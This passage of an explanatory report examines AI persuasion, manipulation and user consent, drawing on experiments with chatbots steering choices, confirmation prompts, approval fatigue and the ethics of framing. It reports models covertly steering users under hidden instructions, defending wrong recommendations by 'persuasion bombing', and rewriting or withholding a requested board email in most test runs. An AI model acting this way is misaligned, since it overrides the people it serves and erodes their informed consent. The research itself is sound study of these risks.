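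After choosing, participants could give up the book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had created real conviction, because people talked into a book they didn't want should have been more likely to take the money. But about two-thirds of people in every group preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40. Most participants evidently didn't care much about their choice, which probably made them easy to steer.

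The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored, and offered the dollar again. In the three persuasion groups, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points from about a third, a drop equal to roughly one in seven of the people who had kept their book. The others stuck with their choice even though they now knew how the chatbot had influenced it. They may have been happy with the book, or choosing it may simply have made them like it more.

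### Argument

An experiment with investments comes closer to the annuity. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two providers of a fund that tracked the same index. One provider charged less for each purchase, and the other took a smaller percentage at the end. One provider is strictly better for any given amount of saving, whatever the market does, even though the choice looks like a matter of taste.

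An invented example shows why. Suppose provider A charges €1 per purchase and takes 4% at the end, while B charges €4 and takes 1%. Someone who pays in €50 a month keeps (50 − 1) × 0.96 = €47.04 of each payment with A and (50 − 4) × 0.99 = €45.54 with B. Market growth multiplies both figures equally, so A is better however the market performs. For someone who pays in €200 a month, the figures are €191.04 and €194.04, so B is better. The two are equal at €100 a month. Few people would work this out unprompted, so advice could have a large influence on which provider they choose.

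The chatbot promoted a provider chosen at random. Compared with people who got no advice, investors were 23.6 percentage points more likely to choose the better provider when the chatbot promoted it and 29.3 points less likely when it promoted the worse one. Changing which provider it promoted therefore made a difference of almost 53 points. The chatbot was no less influential when the researchers told investors that it belonged to their bank and that the bank had a financial interest in the choice.

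Greubel and colleagues also had people without financial training give the advice, and paid them a commission if the investor chose the provider they promoted. These people swayed investors too, but less than the bank's chatbot did. When promoting the better provider, the chatbot raised the share of good choices by 9.9 percentage points more than they did, and it lowered the share by 13.6 points more when promoting the worse one. Professional financial advisers swayed investors more than the untrained people did, but still less than the chatbot.

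*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants, in which AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. AI was also nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations for a charity. Its advantage seems to come from supplying more information, faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and length.

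People also resist an AI less than a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants debated matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many saw little point in arguing because they thought an AI holds no real opinions or can't change its position.

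An AI's answer influences people more when it comes with even a brief justification. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), 165 people answered moral dilemmas, some of them after hearing a simulated AI give an answer that most people would reject. Participants went along with the AI more when it added a sentence or two of justification. They then conformed almost as much as when six other people had all given that answer.

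In most of these experiments, someone had told the AI which side to take. An ordinary assistant might instead take the user's side, because language models tend to flatter people and agree with them (sycophancy). This might entrench whatever the user was already inclined to do. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested this with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, including how to invest and how much money to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, either chatted with an AI or didn't, and then decided.

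The AI was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Yet it moved people away from their first leaning. Without the AI, people who leaned towards giving a lot ended up giving more than people who leaned towards giving little. Across all the tasks, the AI narrowed such gaps by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% had expected the gaps to widen. Even a version designed to be much more sycophantic didn't widen them.

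The most likely explanation is that participants expected some flattery, discounted it, and still learned from the rest. On tasks with a right answer, their accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. So an assistant can change a user's request without promoting anything, often for the better. This is less reassuring when the assistant is used to sell something, because users in the habit of correcting for flattery may not think to correct for a sales target.

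### Personalisation

Since June 2026, users have been able to connect their financial accounts to ChatGPT so that it can tailor its answers to their finances. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) examines how this kind of tailoring affects decisions. In the study, 240 people ranked three anonymised pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with an AI and ranked them again. The researchers had chosen stocks with similar prospects, so no order was objectively correct, and assigned the AI's preferred ranking in advance.

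The experiment varied two kinds of personalisation independently. Matching the AI's communication style to the participant's personality had no reliable effect on the rankings. Using the participant's demographic details and values to choose the framing and emphasis of the arguments raised the share of people who reconsidered their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%, although the recommendation, the evidence and the sequence of arguments stayed the same.

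Results from politics are less striking. Argyle and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that tailored messages weren't much more persuasive than a single generic one. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the subject may explain part of the difference, since personal circumstances can bear directly on an investment decision. If so, personalisation works partly by making advice more relevant. A good adviser would consider a retired person's age and health when discussing annuities, but an assistant can also use those details to work out which true argument is most likely to persuade them.

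### Whether people notice

Most people in these experiments didn't notice the influence. In Salvi's persuasion condition without labels, only 22.3% reported any bias, and 14.6% did when the chatbot was told to hide its intention. Those who noticed were usually right about which books the chatbot had favoured (80% and 68% accuracy, respectively). Even with a warning and labels on the books, the average detection score was only 35.1%.

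Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, found something similar when the advice was harmful. Their 233 participants talked to an AI about invented situations that each had one good option and three bad ones. Some of the AIs had a hidden instruction to steer people towards a bad option. In financial scenarios, people who talked to these AIs switched to a bad option about 60% of the time, compared with 28% or 36% for people who talked to a neutral AI (the paper reports both figures). In emotional scenarios, such as resolving a conflict, the rates were about 42% and 13%. Giving the AI a list of established manipulation tactics added little to the effect of the hidden instruction.

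Most participants still called the manipulative AIs helpful. In the financial scenarios, 13% of those who used the simpler version mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 29% for the version with the list of tactics. The researchers didn't ask about motives directly, so more people may have had suspicions. The stakes were also imaginary, and people might look harder at advice about their own savings.

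Knowing that they are being influenced doesn't necessarily protect people either. Rahman's participants correctly felt more influenced when the AI used their personal details, but they still moved towards its ranking. They also rated its advice as no more correct or trustworthy than other participants did. User ratings, which already favour some disempowering conversations, would therefore be unlikely to reveal this kind of influence.

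### When the assistant changes what it was asked to do

An assistant can also change how it responds to a request without changing the request itself. In an experiment from *When History Overrides Intent*, 360 people played investors who had put $10,000 into a startup and, with an AI assistant, written a letter urging others to invest. Then the lead investor pulled out most of its money. All the participants chose to withdraw completely and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter. The researchers scripted all the assistant's replies.

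For 60 participants, the assistant wrote the cancellation letter they had asked for, and 53 sent it. For another 60, it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the difference. Of these, 45 sent the suspension letter and only 7 sent a cancellation, although anyone who said that the letter should announce a full exit got a corrected version. On average, this group rated the assistant as no more inclined to change their minds than the first group did. People did notice this inclination when the assistant openly questioned the decision or asked whether it could give its view. Only 47% to 61% of them sent a letter, but every letter sent was a cancellation.

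It isn't clear that all 45 were deceived. Afterwards, 34 of them said they wanted suspension, while 11 still wanted to cancel. Even when the assistant had complied, 26 of 60 people later said they preferred suspension, so many of them can't have been very committed to a decision that the scenario had largely made for them. Some of the 34 may have read the letter and liked it. Others may have sent it without reading closely and then adopted its position. The experiment can't distinguish between these two groups.

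Real models do this too. In a related test, six models helped a simulated company founder work through a plan to sell shares to the public. The founder then decided to keep the company private and asked for an email telling the board. The models wrote the email as asked in 9 of 90 runs. They withheld it in 45, and in the other 36 they wrote one announcing a pause or delay instead.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

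All the experiments so far gave people an assistant and either a decision to make or a topic to discuss. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead studied people using a chatbot for whatever they liked. The researchers designed a chatbot and gave it to 3,160 people. After a month, they instructed it to argue covertly against some users' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

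Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the shift was 1 percentage point, statistically indistinguishable from zero. At the end, the researchers gave a different group a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

One reason for the gap is that the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. Of the users it was supposed to persuade, 40% never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added features to steer people towards economic topics. But this explains only part of the difference. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who encountered the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on those people, which is only a fifth of the effect of one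 open conversation. A passing mention is also a weak argument, and the covert messages devoted a median of just 54 words per conversation to the subject, compared with 212 in the open one.

The covert campaign also made its targets slightly more likely to think that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. This may help explain why, as Tadepalli (2026) asks in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, AI persuades people so well in studies when there is no evidence that it does so outside them.

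These limits protect people less when they ask for advice. A retired person who wants help with their savings has already raised the subject, so the assistant doesn't need to wait for an opening or keep its argument to a passing remark. Velez and colleagues tested something closer to this. They paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to be positive about it. The conversations moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

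An assistant that can act for a user also needs to change the user's mind only briefly to have a lasting effect. The covert effect was about 0.10 standard deviations among users whose conversations had offered an opening to bring up basic income in the day before the final survey, compared with 0.06 among those with an opening in the previous week. The researchers caution against treating this difference as causal, because users' own behaviour determined their group. But if influence does fade this quickly, a person might recover from a bad argument about basic income within days, but would still own for life an annuity they had been persuaded to buy.

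## What a confirmation question can and cannot catch

The obvious safeguard before an irreversible purchase is to ask the person again. This takes a few seconds and leaves the decision with them. Heitzig and Potham show that an assistant built on their power objective would sometimes ask for confirmation without a separate rule requiring it. Their proof relies on an assumption that fails when the assistant caused the mistake, so we can also use it to work out which mistakes a second question removes.

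### Why the assistant asks

In Heitzig and Potham's model, the assistant estimates C for each goal the person might have. C is the probability that the person will attain the goal, reduced a little for each step of waiting because goals can become irrelevant over time. The assistant applies an exponent above 1 to each C, adds up the results and takes the logarithm to base 2, which gives the person's power in bits. Heitzig and Potham argue that 2 is the natural exponent. With that exponent, a sure choice between two outcomes is still worth 1 bit, but someone who gets each outcome half the time, whatever they do, has log₂(0.5² + 0.5²) = −1 bit. The full objective also combines power across people and over time, but that makes no difference when one person makes one choice.

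A person's command reflects how they actually behave, including their slips, so it may be a mistake. This gives the assistant a reason to ask for confirmation. If the act is irreversible, the assistant has another reason to ask, because the person can still change course while it waits. But it can't keep asking forever, because the person will never reach a goal if nobody carries out the command.

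Heitzig and Potham's Proposition 8 concerns how many times an assistant should ask before acting. A person wants either A or B, and each of their answers is wrong with probability ε. The assistant commits in advance to a number k, and acts only after the person has made a choice and confirmed it k − 1 times. If the person fails to confirm, a new round begins. A round of k answers ends in the right act with probability p = (1 − ε)ᵏ, in the wrong act with probability εᵏ, and in a new round with the remaining probability, q. Summed over all rounds, the discounted probability of ending in the right act is C = γᵏp / (1 − γᵏq), where the discount factor γ multiplies the value of the goal at each step of waiting.

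In their example, ε is 10% and γ is 0.99. The formula then gives these results:

| Answers required (k) | Acts that are wrong | Average number of answers | C | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 | 0.891 | 0.67 bits |
| 2 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 0.964 | 0.89 bits |
| 3 | 0.14% | 4.1 | 0.958 | 0.88 bits |

Under the best rule, the assistant acts only when the choice and one confirmation agree. Both answers are right in 81% of rounds and both are wrong in 1%, so when the assistant acts, it is wrong about once in 82 times. Requiring a third answer would prevent most of the remaining errors, but the drawback of the extra wait slightly outweighs that benefit. With γ at 0.999, waiting matters less, and the best rule requires two confirmations.

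People who make more mistakes don't always need more questions. With γ back at 0.99, the formula gives zero confirmation questions if 1% of answers are wrong, one if 10% are, and two if 30% are. At 50% it gives zero again, because the answers are no better than chance. Heitzig and Potham explain that as errors become more common, people more often fail to confirm commands that were right.

### Slips, misheard commands and changes of mind

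This calculation fits everyday accidents well. A retired person means to put £5,000 into an annuity and types £50,000, or says "fifteen thousand" and the speech software transcribes it as "fifty thousand". Mistyping a figure doesn't make someone more likely to misread it a moment later, so they will usually notice the error when the assistant repeats the amount. A question that cuts wrong purchases from 10% to about 1% is well worth asking.

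A confirmation can also catch a change of mind if the person has had time to reconsider. Someone who says yes on Monday may talk to their daughter and change their mind by Thursday. If the effect of persuasion fades within days, a question on Thursday might even catch people whom the assistant talked into the purchase. But an assistant that asks "Shall I go ahead?" two seconds after the first yes gives nobody that time. The model doesn't include this difference, because its error rate is the same however long the gap between answers.

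### When the second answer repeats the first mistake

The proof multiplies ε by ε to get the probability of two wrong answers. This is correct only if the errors are independent, meaning that someone who got the first answer wrong is no more likely than anyone else to get the second one wrong. Errors that come from the assistant's own framing are not independent. If the assistant's description leads a retired person to believe mistakenly that they can take money out of the annuity in an emergency, they will still believe it when the assistant asks them to confirm.

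Suppose, for example, that the assistant's framing has misled 8% of people, who give the same wrong answer every time. The other 92% make independent errors at a rate of about 2.2%. These figures are invented, but they keep the share of wrong first answers at 10%, since 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.022 ≈ 0.10.

| | All errors independent | 8% of people misled |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answers | 10% | 10% |
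| People whose first two answers conflict | 18% | 4% |
| Wrong acts after one confirmation | 1.2% | 8.0% |
| Wrong acts after two confirmations | 0.14% | 8.0% |

In the second case, one confirmation removes nearly all the independent errors but none of the others. About 8% of people still end up with the wrong outcome, and asking them more times wouldn't help.

In the row on conflicting answers, the much lower rate in the second case could easily make a designer wrongly think that people know what they want. The misled people never change their answers, so they look like the most reliable users. A designer who assumed independence and estimated the error rate from the contradictions would get about 2%, when the real rate is 10%.

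Real influence might be weaker or stronger than in this example. But in the sponsored-book experiment, most people who had kept their book after a persuasive chat still kept it once they knew about the promotion, and an ordinary confirmation question wouldn't include that information.

Some influence doesn't count as an error in this model. Proposition 8 takes the person's goal as given and concerns only whether their answers match it. If the conversation made the person want an annuity, "yes" is the right answer, and the confirmation has worked as designed. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their objective could lead to "strategic manipulation of human beliefs". They leave open whether that would be undesirable, since the assistant would do it only where it increased human power by their measure, which is little reassurance to the person being manipulated.

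### Who writes the question

The assistant that recommended the annuity also writes the confirmation question, unless a separate component does. If the assistant asks "Shall I set up the guaranteed income we discussed?", it repeats the framing that led the user to agree.

Neutral wording can also leave out important information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that uninformative approval prompts contributed to 31 of them. The prompts showed users the agent's proposed command but not how it would affect their files. For example, a request to run an installation script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Similarly, "Transfer £80,000 to the account ending 4417" is accurate but doesn't mention that the transfer is permanent.

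Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested prompts that described each action without recommending approval. In the study, 113 people with no professional software background each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules.

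In that group, 148 of the unrequested actions went ahead, about 60% of the total. Only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Participants approved the other 133 when prompted. A second group, who had to approve or block every action, blocked about 20 percentage points more of the unrequested ones. They also saw more prompts, 18 compared with an average of 10.9, so prompt fatigue can't easily explain the difference. Yan compared whole designs that differed in several ways, so the comparison can't identify the cause.

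Approving an unrequested action isn't necessarily a mistake, because the person may have liked the idea. But all 133 approvals were for actions the agent had thought of. If each approval is logged as a request, the confirmation question has created a request shaped by the assistant instead of checking one.

### Approving out of habit

People who answer many prompts often stop reading them. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026), a small study of a permission system, first asked 16 users of AI agents about their habits. Only 3 said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used the "Always Allow" button simply to make prompts go away.

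A larger survey of 107 software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), found more diligence. In it, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, a figure the researchers think is probably too low because people were judging themselves. The researchers also warn designers against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. An assistant would make this mistake if it concluded from fifty approvals by a tired user that the user likes to approve purchases.

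The best evidence on how people respond to permission prompts comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, used to ask users to approve its commands by default. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

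The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Low stakes could explain why testers missed so much overall, but not the decline, because the stakes were the same throughout. Habit is only part of the problem, since more than four in five testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session.

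An automated check would do little for the retired person. Anthropic's version looks for destructive or irreversible actions and checks whether they match what the user wants. Buying an annuity is irreversible, so a similar check might stop the purchase and ask the person directly, but that would be another confirmation question. If the check relied on the conversation to judge what the person wanted, the conversation would show that they had clearly agreed.

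People seem to review larger decisions more carefully. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans. Rejecting a plan may often just mean asking for a revision, which is easy, but it does require reading the plan. An annuity purchase is closer to a plan than to a routine command, so people may examine it more closely. In Salerno's survey, 76.6% said they checked requests more carefully when the agent wanted to write or delete something or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected.

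A confirmation question won't surprise someone the assistant has already persuaded, though, so it can't protect them that way. After half an hour of discussing annuities, the person expects to be asked about buying one. And if the same assistant has spent the year asking them to approve grocery orders and bill payments, they will probably already have a habit of saying yes.

Asking users less often could preserve some of their attention for the questions that matter. Li and colleagues built a system that lets users approve an action within limits, such as searching only one folder, and asks again when the agent goes beyond them. In their study, 41.9% of actions proceeded under permissions users had already given. An assistant could similarly buy groceries within a weekly limit and save its questions for purchases like the annuity.

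### Asking the adviser to check its own advice

A careful person might respond to "Are you sure?" by asking the assistant whether the annuity really is a good idea. *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a Harvard Business School working paper, examined how an assistant can respond to such a question. According to Walsh in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and categorised the persuasive tactics in the model's replies.

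When consultants questioned its recommendation, the model tended to defend it, including when it was wrong. It began by adding statistics and other material in support of its original conclusion. If they pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but didn't change its conclusion. With continued questioning, it drew on a wider range of appeals to its own credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user. In one reply it apologised for the confusion and then suggested that the consultant hadn't provided any financial data. The researchers call this pattern "persuasion bombing". (The abstract of Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, mentions 244 consultants. The 72 are presumably those who tried to check the model's work.)

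Stephen Downes, a Canadian education researcher, objects that the model dates from 2023, doubts that the task had a correct answer, and adds that a business student might also defend their approach against a professor. The doubt about a correct answer is fair, but questions about an annuity often have no single correct answer either, and that is when a person most needs an adviser to set out both sides. Newer systems may respond to questioning quite differently, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that they still persuade largely by supplying a lot of information quickly. GPT-4 also did this first when the consultants challenged it.

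Other evidence points the opposite way. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) measured how often language models abandon an answer when a user disputes it. When asked "Are you sure?", DeepSeek-V3 abandoned 60% of its wrong answers and 27% of its correct ones. A retraction was therefore about 2.2 times as likely if the answer was wrong, which makes it useful but fairly weak evidence of an error. When the user made a casually assertive objection instead, the figures rose to 97% and 70%, so a retraction was only 1.4 times as likely if the answer was wrong, making it even weaker evidence.

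If a retired person questions the recommendation, one assistant might therefore respond with a sales pitch and another might quickly back down. Either reply depends heavily on how the conversation has gone and is a poor guide to whether the annuity suits them. The consultants' case is more troubling for consent because it exposes the people who check most carefully to the most persuasion.

The usual advice is to check the answer outside the conversation that produced it. The consulting study recommends verifying facts outside the chat, and *Challenging the Evaluator* suggests opening a new session and presenting the answer as something to evaluate. Ferrazzi and Smith, in *AI doesn’t just make mistakes. It defends them*, recommend a different session, a second model or another designated reviewer. A new session removes the pressure of the earlier conversation, but not a bias that comes from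 the model's training. If a model overrates guaranteed income, it will probably do so in every session, and its second opinion will repeat the error just as the misled person's second answer did. The user can also carry the original framing into the new session. Someone who pastes in the assistant's summary of the annuity will get a second opinion on the summary, so it would be better to paste in the contract.

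## When influence cancels consent

Something influences every request a person makes. A retired person who has never used an AI assistant may want an annuity because a sister has one, or because a newspaper column made annuities sound prudent. If influence alone invalidated consent, hardly anyone would give valid consent. Director (2024), in *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent*, imagines a waiter who won't bring a customer the salad special because the customer would have picked the steak if the waiter had mentioned that instead. The customer's choice depended on what the waiter mentioned, but it was still a choice, and the waiter ought to respect it.

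So influence alone can't be the problem. Brooks (2013) goes further in *Should we nudge informed consent?* and argues that nudges and framing are unavoidable, so the question is how to use them well. An assistant has to describe the annuity somehow, and on this view it may as well choose the description that leads to the better decision.

Robert Noggle answers this kind of argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). In his example, Jones can't avoid bumping into people on a crowded subway train, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a job rival off the train as the doors close. Director replies that if Jones must bump into someone, he should do it harmlessly or helpfully, so the example only shows that we shouldn't nudge people into harm. That reply may work for a doctor who knows what the patient wants, but it is less useful for an assistant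 that doesn't know whether an annuity suits the person, or whose training rewards the sale. The assistant has to describe the annuity when someone asks about it, but it doesn't have to recommend it.

### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

*A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) divides influence into persuasion, manipulation and coercion. Persuasion gives a person reasons to weigh, and coercion uses a threat they can't resist. Manipulation lies between the two and can work on the person's options, information or psychology.

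An assistant that also runs someone's finances could persuade, coerce or manipulate them. Telling a retired person that an annuity pays out until they die is persuasion. Refusing to pay their bills until they buy one would be coercion. The assistant could manipulate their options by making gradual withdrawals needlessly tedious to set up, their information by listing the drawbacks of every option except the annuity, and their psychology by dwelling on poverty in old age.

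Faden and Beauchamp also treat autonomy as a matter of degree. A person acts autonomously when they act intentionally, understand what they are doing, and are not controlled by anyone else. Consent requires only that the act be substantially autonomous, so a retired person can listen to a sister, a newspaper and an assistant and still consent. This answers the objection that all requests are influenced, but it leaves a wide range of cases between control and substantial autonomy, including much of what the chatbots did in persuasion experiments.

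### What counts as manipulation

One account holds that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers hypnosis and subliminal messages but not the annuity recommendation, since the retired person read it and thought about it. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum defend a more influential version, which defines manipulation as influence that the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition covers an assistant that gives every alternative a short, flat description, because readers rarely notice what a description lacks.

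If manipulation had to be hidden, disclosure would prevent it, but the warning and labels in the sponsored-book experiment made no significant difference to people's choices. Defining manipulation as hidden influence also excludes nagging, which is done openly. Counting every non-rational influence as manipulation would include nagging, but it would also include dressing up for a job interview.

On the trickery account, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty mental state, most obviously a false belief, such as the belief that the annuity allows emergency withdrawals. In Noggle's 1996 version, an emotion is faulty if it doesn't fit the situation, and attention is faulty if the person dwells on something that matters little to the choice. Suppose the assistant says, truthfully, that many people outlive their savings. A 66-year-old with a small pension has good reason to worry about that,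 but an 88-year-old with enough money for thirty years doesn't. Saying it could therefore be manipulation in the older person's case, even though it is fair advice to the younger one.

Philosophers disagree about whose standard determines what is faulty. Claudia Mills holds that the manipulator must know that the reasons are bad, while others apply an objective standard. An assistant that sincerely overrates guaranteed income manipulates nobody by Mills's standard, but by an objective one it may manipulate many of the people it advises.

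People sometimes give in to pressure without being tricked. Faden, Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who isn't convinced that a drug is the best course but takes it because refusing would upset the doctor. Saying no would be awkward, though not overwhelmingly difficult. On the pressure account, this too is manipulation. Even if everything it says is true and in proportion, an assistant could do something similar by bringing up the annuity at the start of every conversation for a month, until saying yes is the quickest way to get on to the gas bill.

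Noggle has since proposed that trickery and pressure both work by inducing a mistake, either a faulty mental state or a choice against the person's own better judgment. Others doubt that any definition can cover every case. Anne Barnhill suggests that in practice, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether that kind of influence is a problem. This seems the most useful approach for an assistant, since correcting a false belief does not help someone who has been worn down by reminders.

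Manipulation may leave consent intact. Most medical ethicists disagree, but Sarah Buss argues that people who fall for manipulation still make their own choices. Director similarly argues that pressure and non-rational influence are so common in ordinary life that we would have to revise our whole idea of consent if they invalidated it.

### When the wording decides the answer

Debates about framing usually start with a patient who agrees to an operation when the doctor describes it as having a 90% survival rate, but would refuse if the doctor spoke of a 10% mortality rate. Those two descriptions are logically equivalent, but calling an annuity "a guaranteed income for life" is not equivalent to calling it "money you can never take out again", because someone could know either fact without knowing the other. An assistant that mentions only one of these facts leaves out information, and the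 ordinary requirement to inform people already covers that omission.

The statements "nine in ten buyers get back at least what they paid in" and "one in ten get back less" are equivalent (the figures are invented). The retired person learns the same fact from either one, and whether they say yes depends only on the wording.

Hanna (2011), in *Consent and the Problem of Framing Effects*, argues that a patient's consent to surgery is "simply irrelevant" to whether the doctor may go ahead if the patient would have refused under an equally informative description. Consent normally waives a right. The patient's agreement under an adequate description suggests that they have waived their right against the surgery, but the fact that they would have refused under another suggests that they still have it. Hanna finds it hard to believe that something as trivial as the way the doctor asks could decide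 whether the surgery is permissible.

He rejects the reply that the consent is valid as long as the patient has enough information. The amount of information was the same in both cases and the answer still changed, so other things that affect choices must matter too. He also rejects an appeal to the patient's hypothetical consent.

If Hanna is right, a consent override can't rely on a yes that depends on the wording. The rule against reducing the person's empowerment would still apply, and the assistant should leave the savings alone. But the same reasoning seems to apply to refusals. Suppose a retired person turns down an annuity described gloomily but would have accepted it if it had been described cheerfully. Their refusal wouldn't decide the matter either, and an assistant with no other restriction might buy the annuity anyway because it thought the purchase was good for them.

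Gelinas (2015), in *Frames, Choice-Reversal, and Consent*, denies that a tendency to reverse one's choice is enough by itself to invalidate consent. If someone would refuse after learning more, their first answer was probably not informed enough. If they would refuse after hearing the same facts worded differently, that doesn't show that they lacked information. Gelinas also raises the possibility that people understand one wording less well than the other. In that case, the two descriptions might not be equally adequate, which Hanna's argument requires them to be.

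Director thinks Hanna idealizes consent, since people agree to things because of a smell, a mood or an odd remark. He adds that if irrationality voided consent, others could interfere with competent adults merely for being irrational. That is a serious worry about acting without valid consent. It has less force against an assistant that holds off on an irreversible purchase, although the person still doesn't get what they asked for.

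### Framing as a kind of ignorance

Chwang (2015), in *Consent's Been Framed*, argues that framing is a defect much like ignorance, and that ignorance matters only in some settings. Someone can validly buy a bicycle without knowing how likely serious injury is, even if knowing would have put them off. They can also validly buy it because the seller said that 90% of riders are satisfied rather than that 10% are dissatisfied. Surgery is different because the stakes are higher and patients can't easily find out what doctors know. Chwang argues that when these reasons make ignorance a problem, they also make framing a problem.

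Both reasons apply to an annuity that takes most of someone's savings. Director objects that buying a house is also high-stakes, and that estate agents know more than their clients and probably frame loan rates, yet no one thinks the sale is void. But Chwang also mentions Steven Joffe and Robert Truog's suggestion that patients' consent must be informed because doctors act as their advisers. An assistant that someone has asked for advice also has that role, unlike a bicycle seller.

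A doctor can cure ignorance by informing the patient. Chwang looks for a similar cure for framing and rejects three candidates:

- The doctor could ask what the patient would have chosen without the framing effect. Nobody can easily tell, and in any case the doctor needs the patient's actual consent.
- The doctor could give both figures, as Faden and Beauchamp recommend. But people may cling to whichever comes first, so "90% survival, 10% mortality" and the reverse order become two new frames.
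- The doctor could use a neutral presentation, such as a pie chart. But this is only another frame, and a patient whose eye goes to red may decide differently depending on whether red stands for survival or death.

Chwang himself proposes eliminating the effect, so that a patient who agrees under one frame would have agreed under any other. He suggests explaining to patients that the two figures are equivalent and that people respond to them differently. He cites a study in which advice to "think like a scientist" reduced framing effects, and another in which the effects disappeared after people filled in a questionnaire listing the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment.

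Director is extremely doubtful that teaching people about their biases removes them, and quotes the bioethicist Blumenthal-Barby, who finds little evidence that it does. The questionnaire seems more promising for the annuity, provided the retired person fills it in without help. If the assistant supplies the advantages and disadvantages, its framing will reappear in the list.

If the framing effect persists after a careful explanation, Chwang thinks that whether the person's consent is valid depends on the purpose of consent. If consent exists to secure fully rational, autonomous decisions, the person isn't competent to give it here. If it exists to give people a reasonable chance to opt out, a good-faith attempt to explain may be enough. Chwang doesn't choose between these views, either here or for patients who remain confused after a doctor has informed them properly.

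### Nudging for the person's own good

Cohen (2013), in *Nudging and Informed Consent*, concedes that nudging can improperly exploit cognitive weaknesses but defends it in many other conditions. He hopes it can help doctors benefit patients without overriding their autonomy. Some of his examples are easy to accept, such as a deadline that gets a patient to think about a decision they have been putting off.

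On framing, Cohen draws on Onora O'Neill's idea that informed consent exists to prevent coercion and deception. A surgeon who quotes a success rate instead of a failure rate neither coerces nor deceives the patient. Cohen adds that the patient actually agreed, whereas their refusal under another wording is only hypothetical.

Chwang replies that this argument would also validate the consent of patients who don't know the risks of an operation, since they really agree too. He also points out that someone who takes advantage of a drunk person's agreeable mood to have sex with them may neither threaten nor deceive them, yet the consent is clearly invalid. Blumenthal-Barby, in *On Nudging and Informed Consent*, similarly criticises Cohen for relying on premises he hasn't defended.

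Cohen's defence is for nudges that benefit the patient, so it works best where the person nudging knows what would be beneficial. With an annuity, that is often unclear because the benefit depends on how long the buyer will live, what they hope to leave their children and how much they mind uncertainty.

### Asking people afterwards

Asking people afterwards whether they are glad of the influence is a simpler test, but it is much less useful when the assistant created the preference they are judging by. In *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein say that nudges should make people better off, "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, as Judged by Themselves*, distinguishes cases in which people had a clear preference beforehand, cases in which they needed help with self-control, and cases in which they would be content with the result of more than one nudge or in which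 the nudge itself produced the preference. Someone in the first group, such as a person who has always wanted a guaranteed income, can say whether the assistant helped them get one.

Suppose an assistant steers 100 retired people towards an annuity and 100 similar people towards keeping their savings, and 90 in each group are content a year later. Both recommendations pass, so the test gives no reason to prefer either. The test is circular because the influence produced the standard used to judge it, so an assistant that could make everyone happy with any recommendation would get a perfect score.

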